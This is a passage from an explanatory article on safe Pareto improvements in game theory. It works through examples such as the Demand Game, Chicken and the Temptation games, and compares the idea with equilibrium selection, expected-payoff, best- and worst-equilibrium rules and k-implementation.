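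Some conclusions follow from the constraints but lie beyond the reach of the five rules. Take four regions that all border one another, and only three colours. No colouring works, yet the rules never uncover the contradiction. Knowing that A differs from B and B differs from C tells us nothing about A and C, since with three colours every combination of A and C leaves a colour for B. Similar cases exist for games. But if the only assumptions are those about dominated actions and isomorphic games, with or without the two in the High and Low example, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that repeated use of the rules finds everything that follows. (How much computation this takes is a separate question.)

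### Dominance over ways of playing

Aliceland's parliament could choose without probabilities by using the dominance principle, which compares two options in every possible state of the world. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a safe improvement is an instance of this principle. The options are the games, and each state is a satisfying assignment, which specifies how the players would play each game. Choosing game X in state v leads to the outcome v(X).

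For Chicken and its version with the bonus, there are 16 states before we assume anything. The new game does not dominate Chicken, because in five of these states someone is worse off in the new game. Assuming that the players play isomorphic games alike removes 12 states, including those five. With a third version of Chicken, there would be 64 states at first and still only four after the assumption. The assumption only rules out states, so the friend doesn't need probabilities.

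Removing strictly dominated actions relies on the same principle, but the states there are simpler. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who compares cooperating with defecting can hold the other player's action fixed, because the two choose at the same time and neither can react. The friend cannot hold the players' actions fixed, because the players know which game they are playing and may act differently in each. A state therefore has to include what they would do in every game.

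A research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a safe Pareto improvement as replacing the default game while keeping the players' way of playing every possible game. The players must do at least as well after the replacement as before, for every way of playing that fits the assumptions.

### Only one of the games happens

The friend picks one game, and the players never play the other. Calling one a safe Pareto improvement on the other is therefore a counterfactual claim about how the unplayed game would have gone. Suppose Alice and Bob follow the new instructions and both demand the desert, so that each country gets 1. Aliceland's parliament might complain that Alice would have won the armed contest, for a payoff of 2. But according to the outcome correspondence, she would have led the country into war. Nobody can observe which would have happened, so the case for the correspondence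 depends on the reasons to believe its assumptions.

Even knowing exactly how often each outcome occurs in each game would not be enough. Suppose the players use the mixed equilibrium in whichever game they play, so that each demands with probability 1/4 both in Chicken and in the version with the bonus. Both players then demand with probability 1/16, each player is the only one to demand with probability 3/16, and both refrain with probability 9/16. If what they would do in one game is independent of what they would do in the other, the probability that someone is worse off in the new game is

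2 × 3/16 × (1/16 + 3/16) + 9/16 × 1/16 = 33/256,

or about 13%. If the same dice would decide both games, the probability is zero. An observer who sees only one game at a time could never tell these cases apart. The difference would not matter to a friend who cared only about averages, since each player's expected payoff rises from 3/4 to 7/4 either way. It matters for a safe Pareto improvement, which has to hold outcome by outcome.

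### One scale for both games

If someone had merely moved the zero point of the scale, every payoff in Chicken could rise by 1 without making anyone better off.

We can therefore call the new game an improvement only if we know that its payoffs are on the same scale as Chicken's. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume, in effect, that each player has one set of preferences over the outcomes of all the games. The comparison depends only on how each player ranks those outcomes. The friend has to know that Player 1 prefers winning the desert in the new game to winning it in the old one, but doesn't need to know by how much or to compare one player's gain with the other's.

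In the Demand Game, the countries' original payoff table provides this common scale for both games, because every outcome that Alice and Bob can reach under the new instructions is also an outcome of the default game.

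## What does it settle that Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium leave open?

Game theorists can analyse a choice between games by treating it as the first move of a longer game and finding the subgame-perfect equilibria of that longer game. If each game on offer has only one equilibrium, this gives a clear answer. If the games have several, subgame perfection may allow the chooser either to accept the new game or to reject it.

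### The choice as a first move

Suppose Bobbesia's parliament has signed its half of the disarmament contract in the Demand Game, and Aliceland's parliament must decide whether to sign the other half. If it signs, Alice and Bob play the unarmed game with the pretended penalty for a clash. If it refuses, they play the default game and raise their armies. Alice and Bob learn Aliceland's decision and then choose at the same time, each trying to maximise the payoffs in their instructions.

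This longer game has three players: the parliament, Alice and Bob. The default game and the new game are both subgames of it, because everyone knows which of the two has begun. Subgame perfection therefore imposes three conditions:

- Alice and Bob play a Nash equilibrium if the parliament refuses.
- Alice and Bob play a Nash equilibrium if the parliament signs.
- The parliament picks the game in which Aliceland does better, given those two equilibria.

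Nothing connects the first condition with the second. Alice could win the desert in the armed game and lose it in the unarmed one, and both conditions would still hold.

Game theorists deliberately use this freedom in other settings. When players repeat a game that has several equilibria, they can sustain cooperation in the early rounds by threatening to switch to a worse equilibrium later. In the same way, Alice and Bob could "punish" Aliceland's parliament for signing by moving to the equilibrium in which Bob gets the desert. That would be odd for Alice to do, but subgame perfection permits it because refraining is her best reply once she expects Bob to demand.

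### Nine combinations in the Demand Game

By default, Aliceland gets 2 in the equilibrium where only Alice demands, 3/4 on average in the mixed equilibrium, and 0 where only Bob demands. In the new game Alice and Bob have the same three equilibria, and these are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Aliceland in its own payoffs. Any equilibrium of the first game can go with any equilibrium of the second, so there are nine combinations. The table gives the parliament's best choice in each:

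| Equilibrium of the default game | New game: only Alice demands (2) | New game: mixed (1) | New game: only Bob demands (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Alice demands (2) | indifferent | refuse | refuse |
| Mixed (3/4) | sign | sign | refuse |
| Only Bob demands (0) | sign | sign | indifferent |

The parliament refuses in three combinations, signs in four and is indifferent in two. The nine combinations need not be equally likely, so these counts don't give probabilities. A parliament that expects Alice to win the armed contest, but expects the mixed equilibrium if nobody has an army, will refuse because it would rather have a payoff of 2 than 1. Neither Nash equilibrium nor subgame perfection rules out this refusal.

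Bobbesia gets 0, 3/4 and 2 in the three equilibria of the default game, in the order of the table, and 0, 1 and 2 in those of the new game. It therefore prefers the default game in the three combinations below the diagonal, while Aliceland prefers it in the three above. If both parliaments still had to sign, one of them would refuse in each of these six combinations.

If we also assume that Alice and Bob play the two games alike, only the three cases on the diagonal remain. In one, Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0 in both games. In another, both countries' payoffs rise from 3/4 to 1. In the third, Aliceland gets 0 and Bobbesia gets 2 in both games. Neither parliament knows which case it is in, but neither has a reason to refuse in any of them.

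A mediator who asks the parliaments what they expect may not get honest answers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that players in Chicken have a reason to misreport. Whatever they believe, each can claim to expect their favourite equilibrium, to support their case that they will demand and the other should give way. Even honest answers might not help, because no lottery over the outcomes satisfies two countries that both sincerely expect to win the desert.

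### A game in which subgame perfection is enough

The example of the two robots that share a resource has a simpler relative with only one project. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it the Temptation Game. Player 1's robot can give in to temptation and steal from the resource (T) or refrain from stealing (R). Player 2's robot can control access (C) or leave it free (F):

| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
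| R | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

T strictly dominates R, since it gives Player 1 one unit more in each column. Once R is eliminated, Player 2 prefers C, which gives 2 instead of 1. The robots therefore play T and C, with payoffs of 1 and 2.

Player 1 can do better by ordering Robot 1 to play R, as long as Player 2's side can see that the order is binding. Robot 2 then leaves access free, because this gives Player 2 a payoff of 4 instead of 0, and Player 1 also gets 4.

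In the two-stage model, Player 1 first decides whether to give this order. The game without the order has one equilibrium, worth 1 to Player 1, and the game with the order has one worth 4. There is only one combination of equilibria to consider, so subgame perfection requires Player 1 to give the order. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the result is the same if the players move in turn, with Player 1 going first. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to R and F.

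If Player 1 moves first, Nash equilibrium alone doesn't settle the outcome. Player 2 could plan to control access whatever Player 1 does. Player 1's best reply is then to steal, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing plans alone. Subgame perfection rules it out because Player 2 would rather leave access free after seeing Player 1 refrain from stealing.

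The order to play R is also a safe Pareto improvement, since it raises the players' payoffs from 1 and 2 to 4 and 4. The proof uses only the assumption about strictly dominated actions. It does not need an assumption about isomorphic games, because only one outcome is possible before the order and only one after it.

### A game in which it is not enough

The full robot example, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Complicated Temptation Game, adds the choice between two projects. Each action now carries the number of the project the robot works on. These payoffs come from a draft of their journal article dated December 2021:

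| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (steal, Project 1) | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| T2 (steal, Project 2) | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| R1 (refrain, Project 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| R2 (refrain, Project 2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

(In this table Player 1 does better on Project 2 and Player 2 on Project 1, the reverse of the numbering used earlier.)

Both T actions strictly dominate both R actions. Without the R actions, both C actions strictly dominate both F actions. The reduced game is the four cells at the top left, where the robots want to work on the same project but the players disagree about which one. It has two pure equilibria, worth 2 and 4 to Player 1.

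There is also a mixed equilibrium. If Robot 2 plays C1 with probability q, Player 1 can expect

- from T1: 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q
- from T2: 1q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q

These are equal when q = 3/4, and each is then worth 7/4. Player 2 is indifferent when Robot 1 plays T1 with probability 1/4.

Player 1 now commits Robot 1 to choose between R1 and R2 and to value the results as if it were still stealing:

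| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (refrain, Project 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 2 |
| R2 (refrain, Project 2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

Player 2's payoffs are the real ones. Robot 2 no longer has a reason to play C1 or C2, and the remaining four cells are isomorphic to the old reduced game. Only Player 1 needs to be able to make a binding commitment. Player 2 can leave Robot 2's instructions as they are, or choose an action in person after seeing Player 1's instructions.

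In Player 1's real payoffs, the two pure equilibria of the new game are worth 3 and 5. In the mixed equilibrium, the robots use the same probabilities as before, so Player 1 gets an average of

3/16 × 3 + 1/16 × 3 + 9/16 × 2 + 3/16 × 5 = 45/16,

or about 2.8. Once again there are nine combinations:

| Equilibrium of the default game | New game: R2, F2 (5) | New game: R1, F1 (3) | New game: mixed (45/16) |
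|---|---|---|---|
| T2, C2 (4) | commit | keep the default | keep the default |
| T1, C1 (2) | commit | commit | commit |
| Mixed (7/4) | commit | commit | commit |

Subgame perfection allows Player 1 to refuse the commitment in two of these combinations. For example, a Player 1 who expects a payoff of 4 from the better project by default, and 3 from the worse one after the commitment, would keep the default. Player 2 has no say in the commitment but would lose from it in two other combinations. If the robots would have settled on T1 and C1 by default, Player 2's payoff would fall from 4 to 3 at R2 and F2, or to 11/4 in the mixed equilibrium.

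If the robots play the two reduced games alike, none of these four combinations can occur. Each outcome of the old game then goes with one outcome of the new game:

| By default | Players' payoffs | After the commitment | Players' real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | 2, 4 | R1, F1 | 3, 5 |
| T1, C2 | 1, 1 | R1, F2 | 3, 2 |
| T2, C1 | 1, 1 | R2, F1 | 2, 2 |
| T2, C2 | 4, 2 | R2, F2 | 5, 3 |

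Both players gain at least 1 in every row, including the two in which the robots fail to coordinate.

The pretended payoffs are essential here, but you can't tell that from the equilibria alone. Suppose Player 1 bans stealing but lets Robot 1 pursue Player 1's real payoffs. Robot 2 still leaves access free. The pure equilibria are still worth 3 and 5 to Player 1, and the mixed one is now worth 3 instead of 45/16, so the plain ban looks slightly better than the full instruction if we compare only their equilibria.

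But with the plain ban, the new reduced game is not isomorphic to the default one. Player 1 used to get 1 whenever the robots chose different projects, and would now get 3 in one of those cases and 2 in the other. The same multiplier and constant can't turn 1 into both 3 and 2, so Player 1 is back to nine combinations.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study plain bans, which they call disarmament. Such a ban can still be a safe Pareto improvement only if the real payoffs happen to produce a suitable isomorphic game or the improvement is a simple one, which needs no isomorphism.

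### Why doesn't Player 1 just take the 5?

If only one player can make commitments, that player seems to have a better option than any of this. Player 1 could order Robot 1 to play only R2. Robot 2's best reply is then F2, which gives Player 2 a payoff of 3, compared with 2 for F1 and 0 for controlling access. Player 1 gets 5, which is more than in any outcome of the default game that remains after dominated actions are removed.

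This order is safe for Player 1 without any assumption about isomorphic games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a ban that is guaranteed to be better for Player 1 a "safe u₁ improvement", where u₁ is Player 1's payoffs. The order isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because Player 2 might have received 4 by default and now gets 3.

Once this option is available, subgame perfection no longer leaves the question open. Player 1 can secure 5, and no equilibrium of the default game or of the game with pretended payoffs gives Player 1 more, so Player 1 gets exactly 5 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

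Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this objection themselves and accept that it holds in many situations, but they describe two kinds in which it fails. In the first, Player 2 can't write elaborate instructions but is firmly committed against anything that looks like a trick at their expense. Many people have this kind of commitment because of their sense of fairness and their urge to retaliate. In the second, Player 2 expects to face similar demands in future and wants a reputation for resisting coercion. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect that a reputation for going along with safe Pareto improvements would usually benefit Player 2.

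If Player 2 resists by answering R2 with controlling access, both players get nothing. If Player 2 resists with probability r, the order to play R2 is worth 5(1 − r) to Player 1. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to accept the safe Pareto improvement, and expects to get 3 from it, the order is worse when r is above 2/5.

This reply depends on facts that the payoff table leaves out. In the table, Player 2 gets 3 by giving in to R2 and 0 by resisting, so subgame perfection rules out the threat to resist. Anger or concern for reputation can make the threat credible, but then the table omits something Player 2 cares about or has already committed to. Against an opponent who simply takes the best available payoff, the only player who commits has no selfish reason to prefer the safe Pareto improvement to R2.

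The objection is weaker in the Demand Game because both parliaments can give binding orders and neither goes first. If only Aliceland could commit, it would order Alice to demand the desert with an army, Bob would refrain, and Aliceland would get 2. If both parliaments give that order, the countries go to war and get −3 each.

### What exactly is the extra assumption?

Let E(Γ) be the set of equilibria of the default game and E(Γ′) the set of equilibria of the new one. Subgame perfection allows any pair

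(e, e′) with e in E(Γ) and e′ in E(Γ′).

If φ is the isomorphism that translates the actions of one reduced game into those of the other, the assumption that the games are played alike allows only the pairs

(e, φ(e)) with e in E(Γ).

If each game has k equilibria, the assumption reduces the possible pairs from k² to k, for example from nine to three when k is three. Every equilibrium of the default game still appears in one of the remaining pairs, and so does every equilibrium of the new game. The assumption therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium is played in either game. It only requires that the equilibrium played in the new game be the counterpart of the one that would be played in the default game.

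Research on commitment usually handles multiple equilibria by assuming which one will be played. In Stackelberg games, where a leader commits first and the others respond, Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe that researchers generally assume the followers will play either the leader's best equilibrium or the leader's worst. Either assumption selects an equilibrium in each game separately, so the leader can compare two definite payoffs. By contrast, a player who relies on the link between the games doesn't get a definite payoff for either. In the Complicated Temptation Game, Player 1 learns that the commitment is worth at least 1 more than the default, but not whether it yields 5 instead of 4 or 3 instead of 2.

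The outcome correspondence also covers play that is not in equilibrium. If two overconfident countries both demand the desert, they are not playing any of the three equilibria of Chicken, so the table of nine combinations has no row for their war. The correspondence still pairs that war with the unarmed clash.

In some cases a player's commitment can specify part of how new actions depend on default ones, so that part doesn't have to be assumed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. For example, everyone might know that Player 1 intends to copy a certain public figure or follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. Player 1 can then commit to play R1 if the recommendation is T1, and R2 if it is T2. Robot 1 needs no pretended payoffs, because the commitment fixes how Player 1's new action depends on the old one.

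We still have to assume Player 2's half of the link, which is that Player 2 would choose F1 if they would otherwise have chosen C1, and F2 if they would otherwise have chosen C2. If both players can reveal their default actions, they can agree in advance on a replacement for each default outcome. Their contract then specifies the link between the old and new outcomes, so they no longer need to assume that isomorphic games are played alike.

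## How does it differ from other ways of ranking or solving games?

A solution concept takes one game and returns the outcomes to expect from it. Chicken, for example, has three Nash equilibria. Rationalizability, a weaker concept that keeps every action a player could justify by some reasonable belief about the others, returns all four cells of the table. A safe Pareto improvement, by contrast, is a relation between two games, and checking for one either ranks the two games or leaves them unranked.

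One can also rank two games by solving each with a solution concept and comparing the results. The rules below differ in how they reduce a game with several equilibria to a single value.

### A better game or a better equilibrium?

People sometimes take a safe Pareto improvement to be a move from a bad equilibrium of a game to a good one. The Stag Hunt shows the difference. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. The payoffs come from a survey of equilibrium concepts by van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*:

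| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, but both players prefer the first. Moving from hare to stag would be a Pareto improvement, but between two outcomes of the same game.

Adding 1 to every payoff gives a new game that is isomorphic to the old one and a safe Pareto improvement on it. Hunters who would have settled for hares and got 2 each still settle for hares, but get 3 each. They are better off, although they are still in the worse equilibrium of the new game.

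A contract that binds both players to hunt stag is also a safe Pareto improvement, because neither player can get more than 4 in the Stag Hunt. The contract replaces the game with one that has a single outcome, whereas advice to hunt stag, which either player could ignore, would leave the game unchanged.

### Selecting one equilibrium

If a convincing theory selected one equilibrium in every game, and all players knew the theory, they could coordinate by following it. Someone choosing between two games could then use the theory to predict the outcome of each. This is the best argument for equilibrium selection. It goes back to Nash, who held that a rational prediction should be unique and that players should be able to use it.

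John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published the best-known attempt to choose among equilibria in 1988. As van Damme explains, they required a theory to recommend one combination of strategies in every game, give nobody a reason to deviate from it, and depend only on the game's mathematical structure. A symmetric game must then have a symmetric solution, so in Chicken each player demands with probability 1/4.

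For games like the Stag Hunt, Harsanyi and Selten used two criteria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, which favours the stag. Risk dominance asks how confident a player must be in the other before taking part. If Player 2 hunts stag with probability p, Player 1 can expect

- from stag: 4p
- from hare: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Stag is better only if p is above 2/3. Hare is better whenever p is below 2/3, so it needs less trust and is the risk-dominant equilibrium. (In games that are not symmetric, the two players' thresholds can differ. Hare then risk-dominates stag if the thresholds for hunting stag add up to more than 1.)

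Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, and in 1995 Harsanyi switched to risk dominance.

The choice of criterion affects how the friend ranks games. Suppose the friend can make hares less valuable, so that a hare hunter gets 2 instead of 3 against a stag hunter and 1 instead of 2 against another hare hunter. The threshold for hunting stag falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and stag becomes risk-dominant. A friend who trusts risk dominance expects this change to raise each player's payoff from 2 to 4, although no payoff in the table has increased. A friend who trusts payoff dominance expects 4 in both games. The two games are not isomorphic, and the change is not a safe Pareto improvement, since each player would get 1 instead of 2 if both kept hunting hares.

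Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure also depends on how the game is written down. In their procedure, players occasionally choose an action by mistake, with the same small probability for each action. Listing an action twice therefore doubles the chance of choosing it by mistake, and van Damme describes a game in which this changes the other player's recommended strategy.

A deeper obstacle comes from a theorem by Norde et al. (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*. They considered three conditions that a theory of play might meet:

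- One Person Rationality: in a game with one player, the theory selects exactly the actions that maximise that player's payoff.
- Consistency: if some players are committed to their part of a solution, the rest of that solution is a solution of the game that remains for the others.
- Non-Emptiness: the theory recommends something in every game.

The first two conditions together allow only Nash equilibria. If we fix all but one player's strategies in a solution, the remaining player faces a one-person game and must choose a best reply. Norde et al. proved that equilibrium selection is incompatible with the three conditions together, both for finite games with mixed strategies and for an important class of games with infinitely many strategies.

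Chicken can illustrate the conflict. Add a third player, a sponsor, who chooses at the same time as the others and can either stay out or offer Player 1 a bonus of 4 for demanding. The sponsor gets 0 for staying out. Offering the bonus gives the sponsor 1 if Player 1 refrains and −1 if Player 1 demands. Nothing changes for Player 2. This game has just one equilibrium:

- If the sponsor certainly stays out, the other two are playing Chicken. Staying out is best for the sponsor only if Player 1 demands with probability at least 1/2. Of the three equilibria of Chicken, only the one in which Player 1 alone demands meets this condition.
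- If the sponsor certainly offers the bonus, Player 1 demands whatever Player 2 does, and the sponsor would do better to stay out.
- The sponsor is willing to randomise only if Player 1 demands with probability exactly 1/2. Player 2 then refrains, so Player 1 would rather demand for certain.

A theory that meets the three conditions must select this equilibrium, because it has to select something. If the sponsor is committed to staying out, the remaining game is Chicken, so by Consistency the theory must accept "only Player 1 demands" as a solution of Chicken. With a sponsor for Player 2 instead, the same argument shows that the theory must also accept "only Player 2 demands", so it cannot select a single equilibrium.

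Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite this theorem when they call equilibrium selection "arguably unsolvable". Their claim is stronger than the theorem supports, since a selection theory is still possible if one gives up Consistency. Players may also share a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out for reasons outside the payoff table. But a friend who relies on selection has to defend one theory against the others, which a safe Pareto improvement makes unnecessary.

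### Averaging over the equilibria

A friend who cannot predict which equilibrium will occur could assign each a probability and choose the game with the higher expected payoff. This is the standard way to decide under uncertainty. It can rank any two games for a single player, lets the friend accept a small risk for a large gain, and requires no assumption about how play in one game relates to play in the other.

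The difficulty is that the ranking depends on the probabilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld ask whether two players in Chicken should agree to toss a coin to decide which of them demands. With the payoffs used here, the coin is worth 1 to each player. Let w₁ be the probability of the equilibrium in which only Player 1 demands, w₂ that of its opposite, and w₃ that of the mixed equilibrium. Without the coin,

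- Player 1 expects 2w₁ + ¾w₃
- Player 2 expects 2w₂ + ¾w₃

If all three equilibria are equally likely, each player expects a payoff of 11/12, and both accept the coin. If the first equilibrium has probability w₁ = 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, Player 1 expects 1.35 and refuses, while Player 2 expects 0.55 and would accept. If each player assigns probability 0.6 to their own favourite equilibrium, both refuse.

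If players can make commitments that depend on each other's, they could keep to many agreements besides the coin toss. Folk theorems describe the full range of these agreements, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that choosing one may still require the players to agree about what would happen without that agreement.

Assigning probabilities only to equilibria also leaves out play that is not in equilibrium. The friend could instead assign a probability to every cell of the table, including war, but that would require even more probabilities that the table doesn't provide.

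### The best and the worst equilibrium

Another way to avoid probabilities is to judge each game by its best or worst equilibrium. Computer scientists use both to measure how much a group loses when its members choose for themselves. The price of anarchy, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou, is the highest total payoff possible in a game divided by the total in its worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. In Chicken the highest total is 2, which the pure equilibria reach. The mixed equilibrium has a total of 3/2, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 4/3.

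Economists make a similar distinction in implementation theory, the study of how to write rules that lead players to a desired outcome. Weak implementation requires at least one equilibrium to produce the outcome, while full implementation requires every equilibrium to produce it.

Judging by the best equilibrium makes sense if somebody can recommend it to the players, because nobody gains by deviating once each expects the others to follow the recommendation. Judging by the worst equilibrium suits someone who has to promise a minimum and cannot influence which equilibrium the players reach. Both rules require the friend to know all the equilibria and to assume that the players will reach one of them.

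Neither rule gives Aliceland a reason to sign the disarmament contract in the Demand Game. Aliceland gets 2 in its best equilibrium and 0 in its worst, with or without the contract. For someone who cares about the two countries' total payoff, the contract raises the worst equilibrium from 3/2 to 2. But neither rule counts the contract's largest benefit in full, because countries that go to war out of overconfidence are not in equilibrium.

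These rules can also approve a change that is not safe. Suppose two players get 5 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The pure equilibria are worth 5 and 1 to each player. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 1/6 and expects 5/6. If the 5 is raised to 6 and the 1 to 2, with the zeros unchanged, the three equilibria are worth 6, 2 and 3/2, so the best and the worst have both risen.

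However, the games are not isomorphic, and players who would have met at A in the old game might meet at B in the new one and get 2 instead of 5. Comparing the best equilibria with each other and the worst with each other misses this. Without a further assumption that rules it out, a friend who insists on a safe Pareto improvement must pass up the change, even though it makes no cell worse. If the zeros also rise to 1, the games are isomorphic and the usual assumptions are enough.

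### The worst undominated outcome

The friend can assume even less, only that players avoid dominated actions, and judge a game by the worst outcome that remains. Oesterheld and Conitzer associate this approach with *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which first appeared in 2004. It concerns an outsider who can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. The players trust these promises, and the outsider cannot change the rules, forbid actions or impose fines.

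In one example, two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast machine gets 6, and one alone on the slow machine gets 4. If they share a machine, each gets half its usual payoff. The outsider wants them to use different machines, so she promises 10 to Agent 1 if both choose the fast one and 10 to Agent 2 if both choose the slow one:

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
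|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The fast machine is now better for Agent 1 whatever Agent 2 does, and the slow machine is better for Agent 2 whatever Agent 1 does. So they choose different machines, and the outsider never has to pay.

A k-implementation is a set of promises that leaves the players only desired outcomes and costs the outsider at most k in any of them. For a single outcome z of a finite game, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the lowest possible cost is

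k(z) = the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by deviating alone from z.

In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by deviating, so an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when the outsider can bring it about for free. (They use weak dominance here, so an action needs to be better in only one case as long as it is never worse.)

In Chicken, the outsider can therefore choose the winner at no cost. She promises Player 1 a payment of 4 if both demand, and Player 2 a payment of 2 if both refrain. Demand is then dominant for Player 1 and Refrain is dominant for Player 2, so Player 1 gets 2, Player 2 gets 0, and the outsider pays nothing. This solves the selection problem, but it isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because Player 2 might have won without the promises.

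Each player would gain 1 by switching from refraining to Demand, so an outsider who wants both to refrain must pay about 2 in total. If she promises each player slightly more than 1 for refraining, it becomes strictly dominant, and each ends with slightly more than 2. No outcome of Chicken gives a player more than 2, so these promises are a safe Pareto improvement for the players, at the outsider's expense.

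The argument for this approach is that it assumes very little about how players choose their strategies. Monderer and Tennenholtz regard avoiding dominated strategies as part of any reasonable definition of rationality, but note that the case for expecting an equilibrium is disputed, particularly when there are several. Unlike most safe Pareto improvements, the approach also doesn't require assuming that players treat isomorphic games alike.

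The drawback of ranking games by their worst outcome is that it ignores all the other outcomes. Once dominated actions are removed, Aliceland's worst outcome in the Demand Game is −3, compared with 0 under the disarmament contract. A plain ban on armies guarantees Aliceland 1, so it ranks highest under this rule, even though it takes away Aliceland's chance of winning the desert.

### One choice under every rule

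Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or simply receive $5 each. The rules give clearly different answers if the friend has to choose between a sure 2 for each player and the game in which meeting at A pays 5, meeting at B pays 1, and failing to meet pays nothing:

| Rule | What the friend must know or assume | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Players reach the equilibrium that is best for everyone | The game, valued at 5 |
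| Risk dominance | Players reach the equilibrium that needs less trust | The game, valued at 5 |
| Expected payoff | The probability h that players meet at A rather than B | The game if h is above 1/4 |
| Best equilibrium | All the equilibria, and that players reach the best | The game, valued at 5 |
| Worst equilibrium | All the equilibria, and that players reach one of them | The sure 2, against 5/6 |
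| Worst undominated outcome | Players avoid dominated actions | The sure 2, against 0 |
| Safe Pareto improvement | How play in one option relates to play in the other | No verdict |

Risk dominance favours A here because A is worth choosing when the other player chooses it with probability above 1/6. If the players are sure to meet, the expected payoff is 5h + 1(1 − h) = 1 + 4h, which exceeds 2 when h is above 1/4.

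Neither the game nor a sure 2 is a safe Pareto improvement on the other, because the players might get 5 in the game, but they might also get 1 or nothing. The usual assumptions don't make the two comparable, because a game with one outcome is not isomorphic to a game with four. Even a friend who is almost certain that the players would meet at B therefore gets no recommendation to take the sure 2.

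If the alternative is instead the same game with 1 added to every payoff, all seven rules rank the game with the larger payoffs higher (expected payoff does so if h is the same in both games). More generally, when a safe Pareto improvement is based on an isomorphism, the equilibria of the two reduced games match one to one, and no player gets less in the new equilibrium than in the matching original one. So no player's best or worst equilibrium payoff can fall, and a friend who gives matching equilibria the same probability cannot expect any player to do worse.

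## Are its assumptions about how games are played believable?

The case for disarming in the Demand Game relies on two assumptions about how Alice and Bob play, one about strictly dominated actions and one about isomorphic games. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions fairly weak, but in some experiments people have behaved in ways that seem to conflict with them.

### Ignoring dominated actions

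Let Γ be any game in which some player has a strictly dominated action, and let Γ⁻ be the same game without that action. The elimination assumption is that

Π(Γ⁻) = Π(Γ) with certainty.

The assumption about dominated actions combines the claims that representatives never play the dominated action in Γ and that its presence doesn't affect which other action they choose. The first claim only requires the representatives to be rational. The second is stronger and rules out, for example, a representative who favours an action because it dominates many others. The argument for it is that an action nobody will take, and nobody expects anyone to take, gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining actions to another. Applying the assumption repeatedly leads to the reduced game.

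A similar assumption about weakly dominated actions would contradict itself, because the order of removal can matter. Take this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Centre | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Centre weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If we remove Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, so Player 2 should never play Left. If we remove Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, so Player 2 should never play Right. Together, these conclusions rule out Player 2's only two actions. Strict dominance avoids this problem because every order of removal ends at the same reduced game.

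### Playing isomorphic games alike

Now let Γ and Γ′ be isomorphic games without strictly dominated actions. The isomorphism assumption is that there is an isomorphism φ from Γ to Γ′ for which

Π(Γ′) = φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue for the isomorphism assumption by pointing out that isomorphic games have the same strategic structure, including the same equilibria. If Alice's reasons for demanding depend only on the payoffs, she has the same reasons in the copy. She can also expect Bob to reason as he would have in the original. Harsanyi and Selten required something similar of their theory of equilibrium selection, but they also required symmetric games to have symmetric solutions. The isomorphism assumption doesn't require this, so it allows Alice to win every game of Chicken as long as she also wins every copy.

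Some pairs of games have several isomorphisms between them. Rock-Paper-Scissors is isomorphic to itself in three ways, because both players can keep their actions as they are, or both can shift them one or two places around the cycle. A shift of one place turns Rock into Paper, Paper into Scissors and Scissors into Rock. If the assumption covered every isomorphism, a player who chose Rock would also have to choose Paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that one of the isomorphisms describes how play carries over.

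We don't need to know which one. Suppose a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the friend adds 1 to every payoff. If Player 1 would have played Rock and Player 2 Paper, the new outcome is Rock against Paper, Paper against Scissors, or Scissors against Rock. Player 2 wins in all three cases, so the payoffs rise from −1 and 1 to 0 and 2.

The same is true of any two isomorphic games. Since the multiplier is positive, a player's highest payoff in one game must map to their highest in the other, and their lowest to their lowest. These two matches determine the multiplier and the constant. If a player gets the same payoff everywhere, there is only one payoff to match. All isomorphisms between two games therefore change the payoffs in the same way, so if one is Pareto-improving, they all are.

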